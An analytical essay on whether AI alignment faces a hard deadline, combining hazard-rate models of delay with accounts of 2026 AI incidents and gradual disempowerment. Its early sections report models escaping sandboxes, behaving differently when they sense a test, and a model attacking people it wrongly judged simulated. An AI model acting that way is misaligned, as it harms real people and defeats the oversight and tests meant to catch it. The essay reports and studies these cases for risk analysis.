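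Suspecting that a situation isn't real can make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran AISI's incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated, and then went ahead. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. In these cases the belief that nothing was real served as an excuse, and a model with such an excuse would behave worse in a test than in a setting it believed was real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure anyway, which seems right because the people in the original incident were real.

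The falling sandbox rates are therefore moderate evidence that developers learn from failures. peralice's figures without the added line also support this. But the evidence gets weaker as models improve, because more capable models tend to be more aware of tests. OpenAI has made the same observation about current models and adds that this awareness has already influenced alignment test results.

### Warnings that people see and ignore

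Christiano expected the world to react strongly as AI's effects grew. Yudkowsky offered Covid as a counterexample, which he considered smooth and fairly predictable. In September 2021 the FDA was still working at its usual pace, and nobody was rushing to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of the doses they needed. Despite plenty of warning, politicians never discussed many of the measures he thought were called for.

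AI developers and testers have responded better than that to the incidents of 2026. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. It reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that by 1 October it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, and was able to resume most of the work. OpenAI twice paused training. Anthropic still released Mythos 5.1, but the model's *System Card* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing the recent incidents.

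Most of these repairs make it harder for a model to get out, or easier for people to notice when it does, but they don't make it less inclined to try. Developers have so far learned more about containment than about alignment from small failures, perhaps because a missing firewall rule is much easier to find and fix than whatever in training made a model try to get out. Containment is worth having, but the AI Futures Project expects this kind of defence to fail against much more capable systems.

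Small steps can make a warning easier to miss. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each new system card, describes how the new model scores somewhat higher than the old one and Anthropic decides whether the rise crosses a threshold. The latest improvement in the biological tests was again modest. He expects that people will at some point notice that there has been a step change, and he isn't convinced that this method will catch it in advance. If no step looks alarming compared with the one before, it is hard to say when a company should stop.

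### Learning speed and capability speed

Learning from a failure can take months, as it did with one of the four incidents that Anthropic investigated. It happened in January 2026 with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search, which also relied on AI, had missed a set of transcripts. By then AISI had tested and reported on the much more capable Mythos 5. AISI was faster. It published its report on 4 August and restarted most of its tests about two months later, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in between.

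Let r be the pace of progress in capability, counted in years of progress at the old pace per calendar year. Let L be the time in years from a failure to a working fix in new models, and let M be how much progress a lesson survives before systems have changed so much that it no longer applies. Learning keeps up as long as

r × L < M

Take a delay of seven months, as in the January case, and a lesson that survives one year's worth of progress.

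| Pace of progress (r) | Progress made before the fix arrives | Is the lesson still good? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (the old pace) | 0.58 years' worth | Yes |
| 1.7 | 0.99 years' worth | Barely |
| 3 | 1.75 years' worth | No |

The value of M is invented, and nobody knows how to measure it. It may also vary widely, since a lesson about network security could stay useful for years while a lesson about detecting deception could stop applying with the next model. But the inequality does show that continuous progress doesn't guarantee that fixes will arrive in time. Progress is smooth in all three rows, yet in the last one developers are always fixing problems in systems they have already moved past.

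The pace of AI development can also change before anyone is sure that it has. On 22 September Anthropic stated in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. By November it was telling investors that it might be about to reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

AI could shorten L as well. If it speeds up capability research and safety research by the same factor, r × L stays the same and developers are no worse off. But parts of the delay are hard to shorten. Some failures show up only after months of ordinary use, however quickly AI can analyse them afterwards. Detection may also get slower. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster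 than AISI had anticipated.

The inequality contains no date T, but it still describes a race. Developers who fall behind can catch up by finding failures sooner or by delaying the next model, which they could not do after missing a hard deadline. They lose the chance to catch up only if a failure that nobody can correct happens while they are behind.

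## What delay costs when risk rises smoothly

Delaying a fix does harm only if a catastrophe happens first, so the expected loss depends on how likely that is. If the critics are right that danger follows adoption and that adoption follows a smooth curve, we can calculate the expected loss from each extra year of delay. It ranges from very little to almost everything, depending on how fast AI spreads and how dangerous it is once it has spread.

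### A hazard that follows adoption

The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative risk is the probability that it has happened by a given date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper on slowing AI development, converts the hazard rate into cumulative risk by adding up the hazards to a total H and taking 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a risk of about 11%.

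A hazard rate can be greater than 1 because it is not a probability. A hazard of 2 a year, lasting a full year, gives a risk of 86%. Modest hazards also add up quickly. Gan points out that under a legal cap of 0.0492 a month, cumulative risk could still reach 77% over 30 months.

If danger follows adoption, then

h(t) = c × A(t)

where A(t) is the logistic adoption curve and c is the yearly hazard at full adoption. Economists have used similar curves. One version of the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has an extinction hazard that rises with economic growth but levels off at a ceiling.

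Now suppose that researchers deliver a complete fix at time τ, everyone installs it at once, and the danger ends. The cumulative risk is

R(τ) = 1 − exp(−∫ h(t) dt), integrating from 0 to τ

and for the logistic curve the integral is

(c/k) × ln[(1 + e^(k(τ − t0)))/(1 + e^(−k × t0))]

One more year of delay adds about h(τ) × (1 − R(τ)) to the cumulative risk, which is the hazard in that year times the chance of having survived so far.

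### Three invented cases

All three cases below assume that AI reaches half of its eventual users in year 15 (t0 = 15). That number and the others are invented, since nobody has measured c.

| Case | Fix arrives in year | Adoption by then | Cumulative risk | Added by one more year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow adoption, mild danger (k = 0.3, c = 0.02) | 10 | 18% | 1.3% | 0.4 points |
| | 20 | 82% | 10.7% | 1.5 points |
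| | 30 | 99% | 25.9% | 1.5 points |
| Fast adoption, severe danger (k = 3, c = 2) | 14 | 5% | 3% | 34 points |
| | 15 | 50% | 37% | 50 points |
| | 16 | 95% | 87% | 11 points |
| Slow adoption, severe danger (k = 0.3, c = 2) | 5 | 5% | 22% | 8 points |
| | 10 | 18% | 72% | 9 points |

With slow adoption and mild danger, no date stands out as a deadline. A year's delay adds the most risk around year 24, and even then it adds only 1.6 percentage points. A team that planned to finish in year 20 but finishes in year 21 has made things slightly worse, and it should still finish. This is the world the critics describe, and it is still dangerous, because there is a one-in-four chance of catastrophe before a fix in year 30.

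With fast adoption and severe danger, the same formula produces something very close to a deadline. The remaining risk is less than 0.2% if the fix comes in year 13 and 98% if it comes in year 17. The hazard still rises smoothly, but a planner who treated year 14 as a hard deadline would make nearly the right decisions. The shortcut for estimating the added risk from a year's delay gives 9 percentage points for a delay from year 14 to year 15, but the true increase is 34 points, because the hazard rises more than tenfold during that year.

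Gan's main scenario has a similar shape, but the danger follows capability instead of adoption. It uses the AI Futures Project's judgment that full-speed development would carry a 75% risk of catastrophe over the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. In the scenario, the hazard climbs smoothly from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month, with three quarters of the danger in the last three months. These figures show what the project's judgments would imply and are not measurements.

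The combination of slow adoption and severe danger is the hardest for the critics to answer, because slow adoption doesn't help much if each step is dangerous enough. At the start, with 1% adoption, the hazard is already 2.2% a year, which is more than it ever reaches in the mild case. The chance of catastrophe passes one half in year 8, when adoption is only 11%.

All the evidence about how quickly AI spreads bears on k and t0, not on c, and people disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. Gan contrasts the AI Futures Project's 75% with a forecasting group's 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and with surveys of AI researchers whose medians are 5% to 10%. These estimates cover different events and periods, so they can't be converted directly into values of c, but a critic who wants to show that there is no deadline must argue that c is small.

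### Slowing AI down

So far only the fix has been late. If AI is late as well, the effect depends on what the fix is waiting for.

In the case of slow adoption and mild danger, suppose adoption is frozen at 18% for a year from year 10, then continues along its old curve, one year behind. If alignment researchers still finish in year 20, the freeze lowers the cumulative risk from 10.7% to 9.6%, because it replaces a dangerous year before the fix with a much less dangerous one. But if they can finish only by studying more advanced and widely used systems, the fix also comes a year later, in year 21. The risk then rises to 11.0%, because the world spends an extra year at 18% adoption before the fix.

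Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, generalise the second possibility. In their basic model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology. If the hazard eventually falls towards zero as technology advances, moving faster means less time at the dangerous levels; otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed. They also show that moving faster can be more dangerous if protective measures improve on their own schedule, because the danger can then arrive before the protection is ready. In one of their examples, a faster technology path cuts the chance of long-term survival to zero.

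The dispute over slowing AI therefore depends partly on whether safety research needs time or better AI. Gan's scenario assumes that it mostly needs time and computing power. Each month of safety research at the usual pace removes 8.3% of all later hazard. At the start, nearly all the danger lies ahead and the current model is fairly safe, so a month's pause prevents about 0.12 of cumulative hazard and adds only about 0.002. By month 16, a pause does more harm than good because the current model is already dangerous and little later hazard remains for research to reduce. The 8.3% is again fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard.

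Gan also separates the danger of having a model in the world, which grows with time, from the danger of training a stronger one, which grows with each advance. Pausing development stops only the danger from training. The formula h(t) = c × A(t) leaves that danger out, so it may understate what a pause could achieve.

Waiting has downsides besides risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Considering only the interests of people alive now, he finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

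### An uncertain deadline gives the same curve

Engineers who build time-critical software also describe deadlines by how much late work is worth, using a curve called the time-utility function. In a hard real-time system, as *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) defines it, every task must finish by its deadline. *A Framework for Automated Competitive Analysis of On-line Scheduling of Firm-Deadline Tasks* (2014) covers the milder "firm" deadline, where a late task does no harm but is worth nothing. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, which concerns programs that must decide in limited time, treats a deadline as mainly a property of the utility function rather than the environment. A deadline for alignment is likewise a claim about how much late work is worth, and it can pass without any visible event.

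In the hazard model, the value of a complete fix at time τ is V × (1 − R(τ)), where V is its full value. With fast adoption and severe danger, the fix's value falls from 97% of V in year 14 to 13% in year 16. With slow adoption and mild danger, its value takes thirty years to fall by a quarter.

A hard deadline looks soft when nobody knows its date, and the hazard model makes the match exact. Let F(t) be the probability that the deadline T has arrived by time t. Work finished at τ is too late with probability F(τ), which plays exactly the role of R(τ). Any smooth F has a matching hazard rate,

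h(t) = F′(t)/(1 − F(t))

where F′(t) is the rate at which F rises. If T is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten years, the hazard is 1/(10 − t). It starts at 0.1 a year, reaches 0.2 in year 5 and reaches 1 in year 9.

The conversion also works in reverse. Someone who firmly believes in a hard deadline, but gives it a 1.3% chance of falling before year 10 and a 10.7% chance of falling before year 20, can have the same risk curve as the critics' mild case. If so, that person and the critics would agree on how much risk a year's delay in a complete fix adds, even though they disagree completely about how the danger works.

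Actual forecasts are spread widely enough for this to matter. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord forecasts when AI will arrive that could take over the world if it were misaligned, with a median of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He also breaks down a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. The project has since shortened its timelines, but the older figures are still a useful example. If the current term passed without such AI, the chance of arrival in the next would be 35/72, or 49%. If that term passed too, the chance for the third would be 13/37, or 35%. Treated as a forecast of T, these figures describe a hard deadline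 with a hazard that rises and then falls.

### What a partial fix is worth

The two accounts differ when the fix is incomplete. Suppose a measure removes a fraction m of the danger, leaving a hazard of (1 − m) × h(t) after it arrives. With slow adoption and mild danger, a measure that halves the hazard (m = 0.5) from year 10 onwards lowers the cumulative risk by year 30 from 25.9% to 14.5%. Over those thirty years, it reduces the risk as much as a complete fix that arrives halfway through year 22. Even if a complete fix arrives in year 20, the earlier half-measure lowers the cumulative risk from 10.7% to 6.1%.

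Partial measures also combine. Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock that, as it grows, multiplies the hazard by a smaller and smaller factor, so two measures that each halve the hazard together leave a quarter of it. On this account, it makes sense to release imperfect methods early and improve them later.

Whether half-finished alignment is worth anything under a hard deadline depends on how likely partial measures are to fail. It may be worth nothing, because the missing part may be enough for a system to do irreversible harm. But suppose the half-measure gives an even chance of getting through T safely, and that passing T ends the danger. With the same risk curve as before, the cumulative risk by year 30 is then 13.6%, slightly lower than the 14.5% under a smooth hazard. Defenders of the deadline therefore also need to claim that partial measures will almost certainly fail against a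 system powerful enough to matter. The AI Futures Project makes a claim of this kind when it predicts that control will stop working as systems become superhuman.

Partial protection is also weak under a smooth hazard, because it only delays catastrophe. If c is 0.02 and adoption is complete, the average wait for a catastrophe is 50 years, and halving the hazard extends it to 100. The philosopher David Thorstad examines this in *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model of Ord's in which every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. In that model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century's value, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The benefit is limited because the cut leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged.

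Thorstad argues that reducing risk is enormously valuable while the risk is high only if humanity is in a "time of perils" and will soon reach a much safer period. He considers that assumption poorly supported. An alignment researcher can answer that a complete fix is one way to reach the safer period, and that partial fixes give people more time to find one. This answer is reasonable if a complete fix exists. But if each generation of AI needs new alignment work, there is no single τ, and halving the hazard may be the best anyone can do.

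Even a complete fix for misalignment would leave other dangers, such as people deliberately misusing aligned systems. Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) criticises a well-known estimate of the value of preventing biological catastrophes for ignoring this kind of background risk. It separates biological risk from all other risks. If those other risks are likely to end civilisation soon anyway, removing the biological risk saves far fewer future lives than it seems to. The same correction applies to estimates of the value of fixing alignment.

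### What quiet years teach

Because nobody knows c, a year without a catastrophe changes the estimated risk differently on the two accounts. If everyone knew the hazard curve, we would learn nothing from such a year, and the chance of a catastrophe the next year would be the same on both accounts.

Suppose that adoption is slow (k = 0.3) and that c is equally likely to be 0.02 or 2. The chance of surviving ten years is about 99% if c is 0.02 and 28% if c is 2. Surviving ten years therefore raises the probability that c is 0.02 from 50% to 78%, and surviving fifteen raises it to 99%. The yearly hazard keeps rising under either value of c, but an observer's estimate of it rises to about 8% in year 10 and then falls to 2% in year 15, because by then the observer has mostly ruled out c = 2.

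Now suppose there is a hard deadline, T, and nobody is sure whether the most advanced systems will be aligned then. Fifteen safe years show only that T hasn't arrived. Someone who initially gave alignment an even chance of holding at T should still do so, unless other evidence has changed their mind. Critics who find a safe record reassuring are assuming that the danger has been present in small amounts all along. That assumption is consistent with their view of AI, but someone who believes the danger starts later has no reason to be reassured by the record.

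The record is also less informative than the example suggests, because c could have many values besides those two. With slow adoption, the first ten years contain as much exposure as 0.63 years at full adoption. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only values of c above 4.7 a year, at 95% confidence. Twenty such years rule out values above 0.53, and thirty rule out values above 0.2, which is still ten times the value in the mild case. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that humanity's yearly hazard from natural causes is below one in 870,000, based on a very long record of natural catastrophes and on how long other mammal species survive. AI has no comparable record, so most of the evidence about c would have to come from failures short of catastrophe.

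Ord also worries that many people took "2027" in the *AI 2027* scenario as a precise prediction and may dismiss its writers if the year passes without incident. Kokotajlo's distribution peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, so no arrival by that year was the more likely outcome and would have been weak evidence against the forecast.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats the risk in each year as independent of the risk in other years, given c. When c is unknown, using its average value overstates the cumulative risk. If c is equally likely to be 0.02 or 2, the average cumulative risk by year 10 is 37%, but a planner who used the average c of 1.01 would get 47%. The years share the same unknown c, so a world that survives the early ones is probably one where c is low. Failures can also be linked more directly, for instance when thousands of firms rely on a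 model with the same flaw.

Accepting the critics' premise also means leaving out any danger from inside laboratories, which doesn't depend on adoption. A constant laboratory hazard of only 0.005 a year would raise the ten-year risk in the mild case from 1.3% to 6.1%. Most of the risk from delay in the first decade would then come from laboratories rather than adoption.

The model also doesn't allow for feedback. People who see AI do serious damage might adopt it more slowly or spend more on safety. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, prefers hazard rates that vary over time and respond to people's choices, rather than a single fixed rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give one reason to expect such a response, which is that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so the hazard could rise for a while and then fall. Feedback could also increase the risk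 if AI speeds up its own adoption or weakens the institutions meant to restrain it.

The model's most generous assumption is that people can install a complete fix on any day before the catastrophe, and that it works just as well in year 30 as in year 10. But they might lose the ability to install it years before anything visibly goes wrong, perhaps because they depend too heavily on the systems they would need to change. The hazard rate would then have to be based on the loss of that ability, and the harm from delay would come earlier than the catastrophe.

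## Slow loss of human influence and the point of no return

A hospital can withdraw an AI system from its wards only if its staff can still do the work. The objection from gradual change assumes that institutions keep this ability, so they can take back any permission they give to AI and correct their mistakes. In two accounts of AI risk, that assumption fails and gradual adoption is itself the danger, because many small, reasonable decisions could add up to something nobody can reverse, even if no model escapes from a laboratory.

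### Small disruptions and a sudden collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive risk with accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, usually caused by a misaligned superintelligence. Accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken a society's resilience, until a trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

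She describes the process in four steps, which she takes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another:

1. Perturbation: something small goes wrong, such as a software bug in one AI model.
2. Propagation: the disturbance reaches other systems that depend on that model or share its training data.
3. Cascade: the damage grows as it spreads, because other systems build on the faulty output or have to carry the load of the parts that failed.
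4. Transition: past a critical threshold, the whole network changes abruptly, as glass shatters under rising pressure.

A simple chain-reaction model shows why the last step can be abrupt even if everything before it is gradual. Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. As long as R is below 1, one initial failure leads to 1/(1 − R) failures on average, counting the first. Suppose R starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 every five years as firms connect more of their systems. Over the first fifteen years, the average incident grows from two failures to five, which people might well tolerate. Ten years later R reaches 1, and nothing in the formula limits the chain any more, so it stops only when there are no systems left to break.

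Kasirzadeh's illustrative scenario is set in 2040. AI assistants and connected devices run homes, offices and cities. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and people who know they are being watched censor themselves. Each problem looks survivable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, riots follow, and years of disinformation make it hard for governments to restore order or work together. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail in the turmoil. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

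Her theory allows a modest disturbance to set off the collapse, but the scenario uses an attack on three continents' power grids, which would be a disaster even in a healthy society. The scenario therefore doesn't show how much of the damage comes from the accumulated weakness. She also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing Covid, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Covid supports her point that disruption spreads, but supply chains and economies mostly recovered, so it offers little evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

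### Institutions that no longer need people

Things visibly break in Kasirzadeh's scenario, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which most things could keep working, and some even improve, while people lose their influence over them.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why institutions serve people. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions can't function without people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. AI could remove this dependence, and Kulveit and colleagues think its importance is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

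Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output has gone to labour for over a century. People can buy what they want mainly because they earn wages. If AI does the work instead, people receive less of that money, and firms have less reason to produce what people need. Competition encourages this shift because a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that doesn't. Firms and students also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes AI more necessary when it arrives.

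People might still grow richer in absolute terms, through shares or government payments, while their influence over the economy shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse version, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until necessities become unaffordable. Early wage growth could mislead governments for years. In one simplified projection in the paper, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete.

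The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and until now they have needed people to spread them. A belief that badly harmed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which put a rough limit on the harm. That limit weakens once AI systems can create ideas and pass them on. A small early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

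On this account, governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Profits from AI could have the same effect. AI could also replace the police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order, and it could predict protests and stop them before they grow. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that democratic institutions can survive when the state comes to depend somewhat less on its citizens. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and run the government.

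Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy institution to correct an unhealthy one can just move the problem. If AI destroys wages, the obvious remedy is for the government to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the government for everything just when it no longer needed them. Companies that profit from AI can also spend their profits lobbying for rules that let them use more AI.

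There is little sign of the economic part so far. Nine in ten executives in the survey described earlier said AI had not affected employment at their firms. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment on a much smaller scale, in people's conversations with language models, and explains how this might connect to large-scale disempowerment. Teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, yet produce work that reflects values the people wouldn't have chosen by themselves. If such teams came to do most of the important work, the economy and culture would drift away from human values even though people were still taking part.

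### Why aligned models would not prevent it

Kulveit and colleagues write that humans can gradually lose influence even while each AI system successfully follows the goals it was given, so aligning individual systems is not sufficient. For example, a manager might ask an AI system for a plan to halve the wage bill, a lobbyist for the most persuasive case against a tax on automation, and an interior minister for a list of protest leaders to watch. Each system would be doing what its developers and users intend, but each request would further reduce human influence. Kulveit and colleagues add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process.

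Alignment would still help. One of their proposals is to give people AI delegates that represent their interests and can keep up with faster negotiations, and unreliable delegates would be useless. But the deadline argument is that people will be safe if researchers finish alignment by T, and on this account they would not be. Tax, ownership and the way governments make decisions would also have to change by a deadline, and alignment researchers can't make those changes.

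### The date that matters

The idea that a slow process can have a deadline predates both papers. Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people planning their work around AI risk should focus on the point of no return rather than the takeover itself. This is the point when those who want to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, and it could come years before any AI holds political power.

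He gave three examples. In one, a superhuman system is still safely contained, but nobody knows how to align it and other developers are about to build and release their own. In another, AI persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously. The third example fits the gradual view best. Weak, narrow AI systems have spread through the economy, and they earn so much money that political opposition to any slowdown is too strong to overcome. People could in principle still switch off all of those systems, but they have lost the political support they would need to do it.

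Suppose the harm becomes obvious in 2045 but the ability to respond has gone by 2040. A government that waits for clear evidence would be five years late, and a research programme that finishes in 2042 would be too late to help, even though the harm was not yet obvious. There would still be a deadline, even without a sudden jump in capability or a dangerous model in a laboratory.

The two accounts differ on when the point of no return comes. In Kasirzadeh's, people can strengthen fragile systems until the trigger occurs, at least if they can still cooperate, so the deadline may be the trigger, whose date nobody knows. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, people gradually lose the ability to make repairs. Kokotajlo also noted that people might lose influence over the future across several years, and that the loss might already have begun. If so, the deadline is soft for a long time, with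 each year's delay making the remaining work more difficult, and becomes hard only at the end.

There may also be many points of no return. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, control comes in degrees and exists at different levels. People can lose it without any AI gaining it, and systems far less capable than a superintelligence can cause the loss. For example, a hospital could become unable to treat patients without AI while its government could still pay to retrain the staff. The gradual view holds only if some higher-level body remains able to reopen the decisions made below it.

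### A model of skill loss

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to calculate when dependence on AI becomes irreversible. Their model follows two quantities between 0 and 1. H is how skilled people are at some kind of work, and D is the share of the work they delegate to AI. A third number, K, is the AI's own skill on the same scale as H, and it stays fixed. Skill changes according to

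dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning. It needs practice, so it shrinks as D grows, and it needs existing skill to build on, so it is slow when H is low. The small number ε, set to 0.01, lets people learn a little even from nothing. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. Delegation changes according to

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

so people delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and when others around them are delegating.

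For any K below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes. People either keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and keep no skill. A society's starting point determines which outcome it reaches. As K rises, the boundary between the two moves closer to the skilled outcome, so a smaller disturbance can push a society across it.

In the equations alone, the skilled outcome becomes unstable only when K reaches 1. Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people whose skill and habits vary at random, and the collapse came at a lower K. The fall was steepest at about 0.85, a point they call K*.

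| AI skill (K) | Average human skill at the end of the simulation |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

The paradox in the title is that a better tool leaves people far less capable. The threshold K* stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when the researchers varied their other assumptions. But the simulated people start with a skill of about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 outperforms most of them from the start. This starting skill may partly explain where the threshold lies.

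Recovery is slower than loss because learning depends on existing skill. Take α and β both equal to 0.05, which are values the paper uses or tests. If people delegate everything, a fully skilled population loses half its skill in ln 2/0.05, or about 14 time units. Now remove the AI from a population that has no skill left. Learning starts at a rate of α × ε, or 0.0005 per unit, a hundred times slower than the forgetting was at first. It speeds up as skill returns, and the time to get back to one half is

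t = ln(102)/(0.05 × 1.01) ≈ 92 units

so regaining that half takes more than six times as long as losing it did.

The paper's supplement puts this recovery at about 2,000 units, and its discussion concludes that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Neither claim follows from the equation. The paper's sensitivity test gives 78 units, which matches a start at 1% of full skill. If one unit is a month, ten years of complete delegation would take a little over seven years to undo halfway.

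Seven years is a long time for a hospital, but the loss is reversible. The trap in this model comes mostly from the delegation equation. After the collapse, the AI is far better than the people, so they have good reason to keep delegating, and anyone who stops will do worse work for years while they relearn. Recovery requires somebody to take the AI away and keep it away. Competition makes that hard, and on this point the model supports Kulveit and colleagues more than it supports its own comparison with bacteria that permanently lose genes.

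Forced practice helps, but less than one might think from the headline figures. With K at 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raises final skill from 0.159 to 0.305. The paper calls this preserving 92% more capability, but people who started at about 0.8 would still have lost roughly three fifths of their skill. Keeping final skill above one half requires a rule covering 40% of tasks. Unreliable AI has a similar effect, since each outage makes people practise.

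Park and colleagues based their forgetting rates on studies of people who had used AI. In one, students who had used GPT-4 without restrictions scored 17% lower than others on exams they took without it. In another, specialists who had worked with AI for 12 weeks were 21% less successful at detecting colon growths without it. These results show that people can lose skills quickly. But each result comes from a single comparison, and a model in which skill just declines steadily could fit them equally well.

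The researchers warn that the evidence supports their rates but not the threshold K*, which remains a "model-derived hypothesis" until long-term studies test it. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), which proposes a similar "surrender threshold" for individuals, describes a suitable test. Researchers would follow matched groups with and without AI and periodically make everyone work unaided. If skill declined in a straight line however much people had delegated, the threshold hypothesis would be wrong. A sharp drop would support it and show where the threshold lies.

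The test matters because the model, taken literally, implies that the point has already passed. Scores on professional exams and similar benchmarks put GPT-4's K at 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1's at 0.96 two years later. Park and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds, since exams can overstate how well an AI does real work. A sceptic can object that nothing has collapsed since 2023, and someone who believes in K* can reply that the world crossed it without noticing. The lack of a collapse can't settle which of them is right, because the model's time units don't correspond to any particular number of years for society as a whole.

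### A threshold for institutions

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) extends the idea from skills to governments. It describes a hypothetical world where AGI already helps to decide how governments spend money. Officials respond to whatever crisis is getting attention and neglect prevention. For example, an economist who can foresee a financial collapse leaves because emergencies keep interrupting the work. After enough departures, nobody is left who could tell whether the AI's advice is good. Past the "reversibility threshold", rebuilding that expertise would cost so much more than letting the AI carry on that no institution would choose to do it.

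In the model, C is an institution's capacity to question and change what the AI recommends:

C(next year) = C × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 × u)

Here D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, and u is 1 in a year when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. An institution that delegates everything loses 17% of its capacity each year, so it loses half of it in under four years. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions reach the threshold after 15 to 20 years. Standard safeguards, such as a formal way to contest the AI's decisions, delay this to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it.

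Those dates deserve little weight. The equation has no term for rebuilding, so capacity can never rise, whatever people decide to do. The model therefore assumes irreversibility and can't show it. The two rates come from research on outsourcing and skill loss, none of which involved AGI running a government. The definition is more useful than the simulation. It defines the point of no return by what institutions are willing to pay, and Sahoo lists signs of it that someone could measure now, such as how often officials challenge an AI recommendation and how long experts stay in jobs devoted to prevention.

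### Resistance

The most direct criticism of these accounts is that the people in them hardly react. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the papers by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues too deterministic. Both assume uninterrupted technical progress and a fairly uniform spread of AI around the world. They include feedback that worsens the problem but none that limits it. They also cover too little of the social mechanisms through which people interpret a new technology, organise against it or form parties around it.

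Jedlička has many examples of workers resisting new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and demanded protection from AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. A loss of influence in one country also need not happen everywhere, since the European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government controls both companies and public debate. Jedlička also thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

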